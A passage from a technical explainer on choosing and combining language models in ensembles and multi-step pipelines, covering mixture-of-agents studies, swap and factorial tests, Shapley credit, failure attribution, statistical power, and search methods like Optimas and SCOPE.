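Teams of different models gained a good reputation from research on pooling their answers. In a mixture of agents, several models (the proposers) answer the same question, and another model (the aggregator) uses their answers to write a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that open models combined this way scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4 Omni, the leading closed model in the comparison, scored 57.5%.

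In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models needed to be different. An aggregator scored 65.7% when given six answers from the strongest proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B. The same aggregator scored 59.1% when given one answer from each of six models. Alone, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, so the mixture had replaced five of WizardLM's answers with answers from weaker models.

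Mixing specialist models gave a similar result. Li and colleagues used three small models that were best at general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively, and tested 13 mixes, each with six proposers drawn from these models. On each subject's test, taking all six answers from that subject's specialist beat every mix. Mixing won only when the questions came from all three subjects and the single-model system had to use the same proposer throughout. In that case, taking all six answers from the coding model averaged 59.69%, and two mixes beat it by 0.17 and 0.35 points. When the system was given the subject and used the matching specialist, it scored 62.73%.

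To separate the effects of quality and diversity, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

performance = *α* × quality + *β* × diversity + *γ*

to about 70 sets of proposers on each test. Quality is the proposers' average accuracy, and diversity measures how much their answers differ. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with 2.6 to 4.7 more points of performance. The same increase in diversity went with 1.4 to 2.8 points. Different models therefore help if they are about equally good, but adding models usually means adding weaker ones.

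Mixing models of nearly equal quality didn't always help. On the general-knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2%. Combining six Llama answers gave 71.3%, six Qwen answers gave 69.0%, and three of each gave 70.7%. Llama's 2.3-point advantage as a proposer would have been hard to predict from the 0.2-point difference in the models' individual scores.

Best-of-breed selection would also have given all six places to the best proposer, so this finding is not evidence against it. The winning AlpacaEval system also used two different models, with WizardLM proposing the answers and Qwen1.5-110B combining them. The dispute is about whether several models should share a step. In the SimpleQA experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, three different proposers did better than three copies of GPT-4o.

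### Quality, diversity and the model that combines the answers

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models and found that combining them can help or hurt. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on an easier mixture. Two weaker models can outvote a strong one. But among six models of similar quality, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On a set of math problems, the lead was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

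If a system can only pick one of its members' answers, it must fail whenever they are all wrong. With *β* as the share of questions that every member gets wrong,

accuracy ≤ 1 − *β*.

In the largest test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 math problems, so no vote or selection among them could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A combined system could therefore gain up to 11 points, but only if it could tell which model to trust. On a different set of questions, Chen tried four programs that predicted the best model for each question, and none was reliably better than always using the strongest model. A pipeline can exceed the limit on voting and selection because its components do different parts of the work. On TableArithmetic, a pipeline using the best model for each step reached 100%, although none of those models exceeded 30% alone.

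The correlations between pairs of models' errors, which builders often use to judge diversity, don't determine *β*. Suppose three models take two tests of four questions each. On the first test, all three models get one question right, and a different pair misses each of the other three questions. On the second, all three models miss one question, and a different single model misses each of the others. On both tests, every model misses half the questions and every pair has exactly one miss in common, so the correlations are identical. Yet a majority vote gets one question right on the first test and three on the second, while a perfect selector gets all four right on the first and three on the second.

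*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) measured how much a team improves when its models are chosen for diversity as well as accuracy. Random teams of three, drawn from 11 small models, averaged 71.9% over seven benchmarks. The three most accurate models reached 74.7%, and a method that also favored models with different errors and different preferences among wrong answers reached 75.5%. Choosing by accuracy alone therefore gave over three-quarters of the improvement over random teams. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) is more favorable to mixing models. On a formal logic benchmark, a mix beat the same number of agents all using the best single model.

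The way a system combines its answers may matter as much as who wrote them. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose a simple model of this. Let *M* be the average quality of a team's answers, *O* the average quality of its best answer to each question, and *s* the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The output quality is then *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*, and a mixed team beats a single model of quality *μ* when

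*s* > (*μ* − *M*) ÷ (*O* − *M*).

If the insurer's best analyst is right on 85% of claims and three different analysts average 79%, the selector has to gain more than 6 points over that average to beat the best analyst. At least one of the three is right on 94% of claims, so the most the selector could gain is 15 points, and it needs more than 40% of that.

In an experiment on 42 tasks, a mixed team won 81.0% of comparisons against a single Claude Opus answer when a judge picked the team's best answer. It won 49.6% with a majority vote and only 17.9% when a model blended the answers into one. A judge's pick from three Opus answers won 51.2%. On this account, mixing models does worse than sampling one model repeatedly because blending loses the best answer. However, the win rates shrank by 53–67% when judges that had taken no part in the selection did the evaluation, so the result is weaker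 than it looks.

The data from Li and colleagues also don't fit the explanation well. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that blending produces at best an average answer, but the six models in the AlpacaEval mixture averaged 37.3% alone, and their blended answers scored 59.1%, higher than the best member scored alone.

In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) kept the combining model and the 200 questions the same and changed only the answers given to that model.

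| Input to the combining model | From three weaker models | From three stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One model's answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One model's answer, three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| All three models' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The combining model scored lower with the weaker trio's answers than with no help. The stronger trio's answers raised its score by 15.5 points, but a single strong answer was enough to raise it by 8.8. Adding the other two models gained 6.7 points over the single answer, or 3.3 over the same answer repeated. The "gain from mixing" therefore depends on what the mixed system replaced, and any report of the gain needs to state this. The stronger models could also write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, against 1,024 for the weaker ones, so the gap between the columns reflects more than the choice of models.

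### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in four ways that could explain their results.

| Study | How the components work | Did candidates for a role get the same inputs? | Component score | Compared with | Did the mix win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | In sequence | No | Final accuracy for diagnosis only | 25 multi-agent systems and 8 single agents | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | In sequence | Not for the first three steps | Error rate at each step | Single-model versions | No |
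| Ye and colleagues | Both | Yes | Final accuracy, except for judging | Single-model versions and five other mixes | Nearly always |
| Yuan and colleagues | Taking turns on the same case | No separate roles | None | Single models and one-model teams | Yes, narrowly on one benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | In parallel, then one combines | Yes | Final accuracy, or win rate | Repeated answers from one model | Rarely |

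Sequential steps alone can't explain the failures, because best-of-breed selection succeeded on TableArithmetic and in X-MAS-Proto, which both have them. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) used a three-step pipeline to write exam questions about supply chains. Experts rated the questions higher when the pipeline used two different models instead of one, and higher still with three. It made no significant difference which step the different model handled. If models from different families generally garbled each other's work, the ratings should have fallen. Parallel answers may still protect a system from one bad component, but these studies did not test the same models both in sequence and in parallel.

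The effect of giving models the same inputs is also conjecture. Unlike Bedi and colleagues, Ye and colleagues gave the same material to every model they compared for a step, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, models and software. Neither study scored its models both with and without the same inputs and then built a system from each set of scores.

There is better evidence that the outcome depends on what the component score measures. In the clinical study, replacing only the badly chosen gatherer closed more than half of the gap to the top system. Ye and colleagues scored planners by the final answers their plans led to, which would expose a planner that stopped too early or wrote unusable plans. This evidence supports the choice of score as a cause of the clinical failure, but it doesn't prove that the same difference explains the success of X-MAS, since Ye and colleagues never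 built a system using worse scores.

The X-MAS results are compatible with the optimization paradox, because a best-of-breed system can beat every single-model version and still lose to another mix of models. But a stricter comparison doesn't explain why the clinical system did badly. It also lost to most of the single-model pipelines in its own study, so it would have done poorly in a comparison like X-MAS's too.

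## How to test whether a combination works

To test a combination, a builder has to run the whole system on cases with known answers. If any of eight models can fill each step of a three-step pipeline, testing every combination means running 512 systems. Testing fewer combinations takes less work but leaves more unknown.

| Design | Systems to run | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
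| Baselines | 13 | Whether best-of-breed loses to a simple alternative | Why it loses, or which mix is best |
| Single swaps from one baseline | 22 | What each model would change in the current system | Whether two changes work well together |
| Balanced subset | 64 | The average effect of each model in each step | Which effects come from particular pairings |
| Table of pairings for two steps | 64 | The best pair, and how the two steps interact | What happens when the third step changes |
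| Every combination | 512 | All of these | How new models or different cases would turn out |

### The minimum test

The least a builder should do is run the best-of-breed system on cases that played no part in choosing the models. The same cases should also go to:

- the best single model, doing the whole task alone
- eight pipelines that each use one model throughout
- three runner-up systems, each of which gives one step to its second-highest scorer and leaves the other two steps unchanged

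If a single model working alone performs best, the pipeline may not be worth having. If a pipeline that uses one model for every step performs best, mixing models hasn't helped. If a pipeline with the runner-up model at one step clearly performs best, the component score for that step probably ranks the models wrongly.

In the clinical study by Bedi and colleagues, several of these baselines would have exposed the problem. Two of them are Gemini Flash alone and the system with GPT-4o replaced by Claude, which ranked second at gathering information.

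These 13 systems protect a builder from a bad choice, but they leave 500 of the 512 possible pipelines untested.

### Why the conditions have to match

A comparison of models is hard to interpret if the systems also differ in their tools, their time limits or the way a program reads their answers. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchAgent, a framework that holds these things constant. The researchers ran a single agent and six multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks totaling 3,302 tasks. Every system used GPT-4.1 and had the same tools, scoring rules and step limits.

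The single agent averaged 76.7%. One group, EvoAgent, did better with 79.7%, and the other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%.

The study also includes a comparison without matched conditions. A team of agents running on GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents, answered 66.7% of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and reading files. In BenchAgent, the single agent answered 37.6% and the best group 46.7%. The tests used the same model and questions but differed in software, task batching and execution limits. Fu and colleagues therefore report the result separately and don't credit the gain to any one feature. A company could still use such a comparison to choose a product, but not to work out which component to change.

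Budgets are harder to match than tools. BenchAgent's systems had the same step limits but processed very different amounts of text, from about 7,700 tokens per task for one system to 103,000 for ChatEval, which used more than four times as much text as the single agent and still scored lower overall. EvoAgent used 27% more text to get its 3-point lead, so the lead might shrink under an equal budget. A builder can either set the same token limit for every system or report token use alongside accuracy.

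The mix of test cases also affects which system looks better. ChatEval beat the single agent by 22 points at following detailed instructions, but on a set of competition math problems it scored 4.4% and the single agent scored 48.9%. An insurer that tests mostly on burst-hose claims could easily choose the wrong system if most of its claims are for storm damage.

### Swapping one component

In a swap test, the builder replaces one component, keeps the rest the same and runs both versions on the same cases. With eight models and three steps, testing every one-component swap takes one baseline system plus seven alternatives for each step, or 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 systems. These tests can reveal rank reversals.

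The builder has to decide whether to keep the old prompt or tune it for each candidate model. Keeping the old prompt shows what would happen if someone switched models and changed nothing else. Tuning the prompt shows more of what a new model could do, but the comparison is fair only if every candidate, including the current model, gets the same amount of tuning.

A swap test measures how a model performs with one particular set of other models. In the earlier invented example, reader A and analyst C decided 70% of claims correctly. Replacing A with reader B raised this to 82%, and replacing C with analyst D instead raised it to 80%, but making both changes raised it only to 76%. The insurer should therefore make one change, then test the next on the updated system. After switching to reader B, it would find that switching to analyst D lowers accuracy from 82% to 76%.

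### Tables of pairings

A builder can use a table of pairings to test every model in one step with every model in another. Eight models give 64 pairs, and in a three-step pipeline the remaining step stays fixed. Using this method, Hua and colleagues found two planners whose ranking reversed depending on the solver. With eight models available for each of three steps, testing every change to one or two steps requires the baseline, 21 systems with one step changed and 147 with two steps changed, for a total of 169.

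Researchers who train agents to play cooperative games use similar tables. Agents that learn together can settle on arbitrary conventions that nobody else understands, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains. Hu and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. The diagonal of their table shows how well each agent does with its training partner, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. Agents trained with one existing method coordinated well with their training partners but failed with every other agent trained the same way.

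*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes between partners trained by the same method and partners trained by different methods. A builder could similarly distinguish between models from the same company and models from different companies.

Language models don't normally train as partners, so they are less likely to develop private conventions. But the same table can test whether sharing a backbone helps. Pairs on the diagonal use one model twice, and the other pairs mix two models. Within each group, every model appears equally often in both roles, so strong and weak models affect both averages equally. A higher average on the diagonal would therefore be evidence that sharing a backbone helps. The systems that Bedi and colleagues compared lacked this balance.

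Chen and colleagues' results for TableArithmetic, a synthetic test that uses one model to find a sum and one to solve it, form a complete table of this kind. Pairs that used the same model for both steps averaged 5.6%, and mixed pairs averaged 10.0%. Two pairs with Gemini as the solver account for most of the mixed pairs' success, so the results don't show that mixing is generally better, but there is no sign that it is worse.

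### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination, so 512 systems at 1,190 cases each would require about 609,000 pipeline runs. Testing a balanced subset of 64 systems is still enough to estimate how well each model does on average in each step.

To build the subset, number the models from 0 to 7. For each of the 64 pairs of a reader *r* and an analyst *a*, use the writer whose number is the remainder when *r* + *a* is divided by 8. Reader 5 and analyst 6, for example, get writer 3. Each model then fills each role in eight systems, and for any two roles, every pair of models occurs exactly once. The average score of the eight systems in which a model fills a role estimates how good it is in that role.

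The weakness of this design is easiest to see with two models, X and Y, where the balanced subset has four systems:

| Reader | Analyst | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | X |
| Y | Y | X |
| X | Y | Y |
| Y | X | Y |

The reader and the analyst share a backbone whenever X is the writer, but never when Y is. If sharing a backbone makes the reader's notes more useful to the analyst, X will look like the better writer even if both write equally well. The 64-system design has the same problem in a less obvious form, so it can't separate average effects from interactions.

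When interactions are small, though, the balanced subset needs far fewer runs than single swaps. With 149 cases per system, it takes about 9,500 runs in total and gives every model about 1,190 runs in every role. If the runs are independent, single swaps would need 1,190 cases per system, or about 26,200 runs, to compare two models with roughly the same precision. A sensible plan is to use the subset to rule out models that do badly in a role with almost any partners. If three models remain for each step, the builder can then test all 27 combinations.

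### Correcting one component's output

Swap tests compare available models. Oracle substitution replaces a component's output with the correct one, to measure how much a perfect component would help the system. For example, the insurer could give the analyst notes that staff have checked against the documents. If correct decisions rose from 75% to 88%, the reader's mistakes would account for about 13 points, and the remaining errors would have to come from later steps. The test shows where a better model would help most, but not whether such a model exists.

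Correct intermediate outputs are often unavailable. For *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid crowd workers to create them for a system that wrote captions for photographs. Its three components were a detector that listed words for what was in the picture, a language model that turned those words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a ranker that chose the best caption. The workers corrected the output of one component at a time, and the rest of the system then ran as usual. Workers also judged the captions for 1,000 images.

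| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the ranker. The ranker's result needs some caution because people both picked its captions and judged the final ones, so the correction came close to selecting captions by the same kind of judgment used to score them. The correction was also limited because, for about a fifth of the images, none of the ten captions workers could choose from was satisfactory.

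The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything gained 29.1, so on average the components interacted little. But a correction could make an individual caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model wrote about a person instead of a bear, because it assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

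Correcting all three components cost $1,850, including the evaluation. A strong language model could now make many of these corrections for less, but someone would have to check them. The method also simulates a perfect component, and a real replacement will fall short. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to see what a more realistic improvement would achieve.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

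When several components change at once, a builder may want to know how much each contributed. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a standard way to divide the credit. For component *i* out of *n*,

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is a group of components that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of components in it, and *v*(*S*) is the end-to-end performance after replacing only that group. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The Shapley value is the average gain from replacing component *i*, taken over every possible order of replacing the components one by one.

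With two components, there are only two orders. These are the gains for the insurer that starts with reader A and analyst C and switches to reader B and analyst D:

| Order | Gain from the new reader | Gain from the new analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Reader first | +12 (70% to 82%) | −6 (82% to 76%) |
| Analyst first | −4 (80% to 76%) | +10 (70% to 80%) |
| **Shapley value** | **+4** | **+2** |

The values always add up to the total change, in this case the 6 points from 70% to 76%, so they are good for dividing credit. They are less reliable for choosing components. Both values are positive here, but replacing both components gives 76%, while replacing only the reader gives 82%.

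In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to choose models in a benchmark called CapaBench. Their agent had four components, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on failures. By default, all four ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model. For each of nine other models, they tested all 16 ways of substituting it for Llama-3-8B in some, all or none of the components. They then built a mixed system based on the Shapley values.

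| Task | Best single model | Mix chosen by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Travel planning | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Booking flights | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Proving theorems | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Controlling robots | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Using an operating system | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The mix won on four tasks, tied on two and lost on one. On the robot task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest value for all four components, so the mix presumably used Claude throughout. Each task had only 100 to 500 items, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also appear to have tested the mixes on the same tasks they used to calculate the values, which would favor the mixes.

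CapaBench tested 136 systems, whereas testing every mix of the ten models would have required 10,000. It needed fewer because it tested each model only alongside itself and Llama. For example, it didn't measure how well Claude's reasoning worked with GPT-4's actions until the final mix. The method therefore can't predict whether the best models for each step will work well together.

The starting system also matters. On algebra, replacing only the planner with Claude lowered accuracy from 21.6% to 18.4%. Using Claude for the action step too raised accuracy to 63.2%, and adding it for reasoning raised accuracy to 78.0%. When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot task with GPT-3.5 as the default model, 92% of model pairs kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, close to the 50% expected by chance.

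Each additional component doubles the number of groups to test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an estimate that used 93% fewer resources in a test with four agents.

### Tracing failures to a component

Builders can also try to work out which component caused a failed run, most simply by saving every component's output during the end-to-end test. Fu and colleagues did this for 371 math problems that ChatEval attempted. In 36 of them, the first agent had the right answer but the group's final answer was wrong. The first agent was wrong and the final answer right in only 6.

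Most failures are harder to trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Automatic tracing has improved greatly since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly which step had gone wrong. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first had a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then traced suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

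| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results from Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, shorter runs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, longer runs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

One of DeFA's successes involved a question about how many films appeared on two rankings. One agent found the right table, but the next overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, so the system answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the step with the oversight, although the wrong total appeared only later.

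The high scores on Who&When Pro don't necessarily carry over to ordinary failures, which often contain several mistakes. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failure in the benchmark comes from injecting one error into a successful run. The 80.3% also includes single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out of its own tests because tracing their failures is nearly a solved problem.

On natural failures, the best methods identify the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step about half the time. That is accurate enough to suggest which component to try swapping first, but not to decide which one to replace. The definition also shifts blame toward upstream components. Suppose the reader omits the plumber's remark about a slow leak, and the analyst approves the claim without questioning a vague note. Correcting either mistake might have led to the right decision, but the reader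 is at fault under this definition because its mistake came first.

#### Checking the diagnosis by rerunning

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a builder can't tell from a log whether a step caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. To show that the step was the cause, the builder has to return the system to that point, change only the suspected mistake and let the run continue. *DoVer* (2025) does this by editing the coordinating agent's messages. The edits fixed 18% to 28% of failed runs in one framework and 49% in another.

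A system restored to an earlier point may not continue as it originally did if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system whose tools failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position fixed every case. The final results were the same even before the fix, so this fault might not have misled a builder who looked only at final answers.

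The rerun should also use the model that will do the job in practice. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that a stronger model's estimates of whether a step helped or hurt matched a weaker model's actual results only 66% to 72% of the time.

### How many cases are enough

For a system that is right with probability *p*, the standard error of its accuracy on *N* cases is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*).

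An accuracy of 75% measured on the 1,190 cases in the clinical study has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If two systems' results are independent, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing for an interaction requires four systems, because it compares one component's lead over an alternative when each is paired with two different partners. Under the same assumption, the difference between the two leads has a standard error of 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 points.

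In the clinical study, the leads differed by about 2 points, less than one standard error. With independent runs, a builder would need about 14,700 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. Dividing the difference by four to get the interaction effect doesn't make it easier to detect, because the standard error is also divided by four.

#### Using the same cases for both systems

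A paired analysis is more precise because it compares the systems case by case. These are the results for the best-of-breed system and the top system on the same patients. Bedi and colleagues report the figure of 174, and the other numbers follow from the two accuracies.

| | Best-of-breed right | Best-of-breed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Top system right** | 747 | 174 |
| **Top system wrong** | 58 | 211 |

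Like the earlier comparison of two readers, McNemar's test uses only the cases where the systems disagree, in this case 232 patients. If the systems were equally accurate, these patients should split about evenly. With *b* and *c* as the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (174 − 58)² ÷ 232 = 58.

If only chance were at work, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a value of 58 is almost certainly not due to chance. Pairing also reduces the standard error of the gap from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Without pairing, the study would have needed about twice as many patients for the same precision.

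Smaller tests often give much less clear results. Fu and colleagues compared ChatEval with another group, Jarvis, on 163 GAIA questions. Jarvis correctly answered 33 questions that ChatEval got wrong, and ChatEval correctly answered 18 that Jarvis got wrong. Jarvis's lead is 9 percentage points, but the statistic is only 4.4. If the two groups were equally accurate, the exact chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 5%.

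The same idea works for interactions. For each case, write 1 if a system is right and 0 if it is wrong, then calculate

*d* = (*y*₁₁ − *y*₁₂) − (*y*₂₁ − *y*₂₂),

where the first subscript is the upstream model and the second is the downstream model. The average of *d* is the difference between the two leads, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √*N*. Cases that all four systems get right, or all get wrong, contribute nothing but zeros. With 1,190 cases, a 2-point difference would just reach the usual threshold if *d* were nonzero for no more than about 12% of them. Pairing therefore makes a small interaction detectable only when the four systems mostly agree. Anyone who publishes such a study should release the result for every case, since overall accuracies aren't enough for this calculation.

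Repeating a test is useful, but it doesn't replace testing more cases. Fu and colleagues ran their benchmarks three times, and EvoAgent beat the single agent by 3.0, 3.2 and 3.0 points, so its lead wasn't a fluke of one run. But all three runs used the same questions, and one benchmark had only 30, so the repeats can't show how the systems would do on different questions.

### Testing again after choosing

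When a builder uses a set of cases to choose a combination, the winner's score on those cases is probably too high, as with the best of the 26 clinical systems. The overestimate grows with the number of systems compared. If 64 systems were equally good and their results independent, the winner on 1,190 cases would score about 3 points above its true accuracy. The builder therefore needs three sets of cases, one for scoring the components, one for comparing combinations and one for a single final test. If the final result is disappointing and the builder tries other models, the next final test needs new cases. The insurer could use next month's claims.

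The result also applies only to the models tested. Fu and colleagues compared six groups with a single agent on GAIA. Three of the groups did better than the single agent with GPT-4.1, but all six did worse with Qwen3-32B, although each of these results comes from one run. A newer model, GLM-5, answered 65% of the questions correctly as a single agent, more than any of the GPT-4.1 groups in the same framework. A new model can therefore make a pipeline unnecessary.

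Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so builders should use a dated version where one is available. When a new model comes out, a reasonable first test for a three-step pipeline compares six systems: the current one, three versions that each use the new model in a different step, one that uses it in every step, and the new model alone, without the pipeline. Saving the current system's result on every case lets builders make a paired comparison even after a supplier withdraws one of the system's models.

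## Choosing models with the whole system in view

With 23 candidate models, a five-step pipeline has more than six million possible combinations. That is too many to test, so automatic search methods use earlier results to choose what to try next. LLMSelector guides its search with a language model's assessments of each component. Other methods learn component scores from end-to-end results, look for the cheapest combination that is good enough, or change prompts and models together.

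### Optimas: learning a component score from the final result

An ordinary component score can reward something the system doesn't need. Shirley Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, instead train a score for each component to predict how well the whole system will do. For the insurer's reader, the training would work like this:

1. The reader writes two different notes on the same old claim.
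2. The rest of the pipeline processes each note several times, and the builder averages the final results.
3. The note with the better average becomes the preferred one.
4. A small language model learns to give the preferred note the higher score.

The training minimizes

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*u*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵘ).

Here *x* is the claim documents, *y*⁺ the preferred note, *y*⁻ the other note and *r* the score. The loss is close to zero when the preferred note scores much higher, and it grows as the other note's score approaches and then exceeds the preferred note's. If notes that mention the dripping hose lead to more correct decisions, *r* should come to be higher for them, even if nobody listed the hose as something to check.

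Optimas then picks a component at random and adjusts it to raise the component's score. It can rewrite a prompt, fine-tune a model, change a setting or choose a different model. It keeps the change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set (20 cases in the experiments).

Each change makes the scores less reliable, because a new analyst may need different information from a note, and a new reader may write notes unlike any in the analyst's training pairs. Optimas therefore collects a few new pairs and updates the scores after every accepted change.

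Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems. All the scores below run from 0 to 100.

| System | Test cases | Before tuning | Best rival method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 99 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
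| Programming | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for two of the systems it doesn't use the highest alternative score in its own table. Correcting this lowers the average to 10.6%. The gains in product recommendation and programming amount to only about two test cases each.

Only the system for medical questions involves choosing models. For each question, it picks one of seven models to analyze the background text and one to answer. Optimas beat LLMSelector by 1.2 points, or six questions, but it had also tuned the prompts. This is weak evidence that a learned score chooses better models, but Optimas needed far fewer runs of the system, about 520 compared with LLMSelector's 2,800.

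The learned scores seem to measure something useful. Given two outputs from a component, the one with the higher score led to a better final result 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better output 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A language model may therefore not be able to tell which intermediate output will help the system.

Any faults in the end-to-end measure also carry over to a learned score. On the questions that combine several facts, short answers came to receive higher learned scores because the final measure penalizes extra words.

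Wu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve the system. Improving it further may require changing two components at once, so Optimas could get stuck on TableArithmetic just as greedy search did.

### SCOPE: the cheapest combination that is good enough

When a builder picks the cheapest adequate model for each step separately, a cheap model's subtle mistake can leave an expensive model downstream reasoning from bad input, as *AgentRouter* (2026) explains. SCOPE, the method from Huang and colleagues, evaluates whole combinations instead. The builder sets a minimum quality, and SCOPE searches for the cheapest combination that meets it.

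For every combination, SCOPE keeps a range of plausible values for average cost and average quality. It estimates untested combinations from tested ones that share most of their models. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with one cheap model in every step, plus every system that differs from this one in a single step. Test them all on one case, drop the worse half, double the number of cases and repeat until one system is left.
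2. Rule out every combination that would miss the quality limit even at the top of its range. From the rest, pick the one with the lowest possible cost.
3. Test this candidate one case at a time, starting with the cases whose results are most uncertain. Drop it as soon as the ranges show that it can't meet the limit or can't be cheaper than the best system so far.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bottom of its quality range meets the limit and the top of its cost range is no higher than the current choice's.
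5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Dropping candidates early saves most of the money. On one task, SCOPE ruled out 79% of its candidates within the first 40 of 156 cases.

Huang and colleagues tested SCOPE on three data-processing tasks with 23 models. They required 99% of the quality of a system that used GPT-5.2 in every step. The table shows the cost per 1,000 queries and the accuracy on new cases.

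| Task | GPT-5.2 in every step | Cheapest of seven rival methods | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning questions into database queries | $23.50, 34% | $10.40, 35% | $0.80, 41% |
| Converting data to another format | $4.38, 37% | $0.50, 51% | $0.22, 39% |
| Filling in missing data | $4.28, 74% | $0.21, 90% | $0.10, 88% |

SCOPE found the cheapest system for each of the three tasks, and each system was more accurate than using GPT-5.2 for every step. However, GPT-5.2 was a weak baseline on at least one task, missing data, where every other combination the methods chose scored between 87% and 90%.

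On format conversion, the cheapest rival was simple random search, whose system cost about twice as much as SCOPE's but was 12 points more accurate. SCOPE does not reward quality above the limit, so it is the wrong tool for a builder who wants the most accurate system. LLMSelector saved little or nothing in this comparison, but it is designed to maximize accuracy rather than save money, and Huang and colleagues ran it without its diagnoser.

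SCOPE has a proof that its choice will very probably meet the quality limit on the cases used for the search. The proof requires the builder to know how much results vary between runs and how similar related combinations are. Huang and colleagues give 0.5 as a safe value for the variation in quality but used 0.001 in their experiments, so the proof covers those runs only if the models' results hardly varied. SCOPE still never broke the limit during the searches. Strong interactions would make SCOPE's estimates less reliable. On TableArithmetic, replacing one model could raise accuracy from 0% to 100%, so the scores of similar combinations would have been a poor guide to a system's own score.

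### Tuning the components to each other

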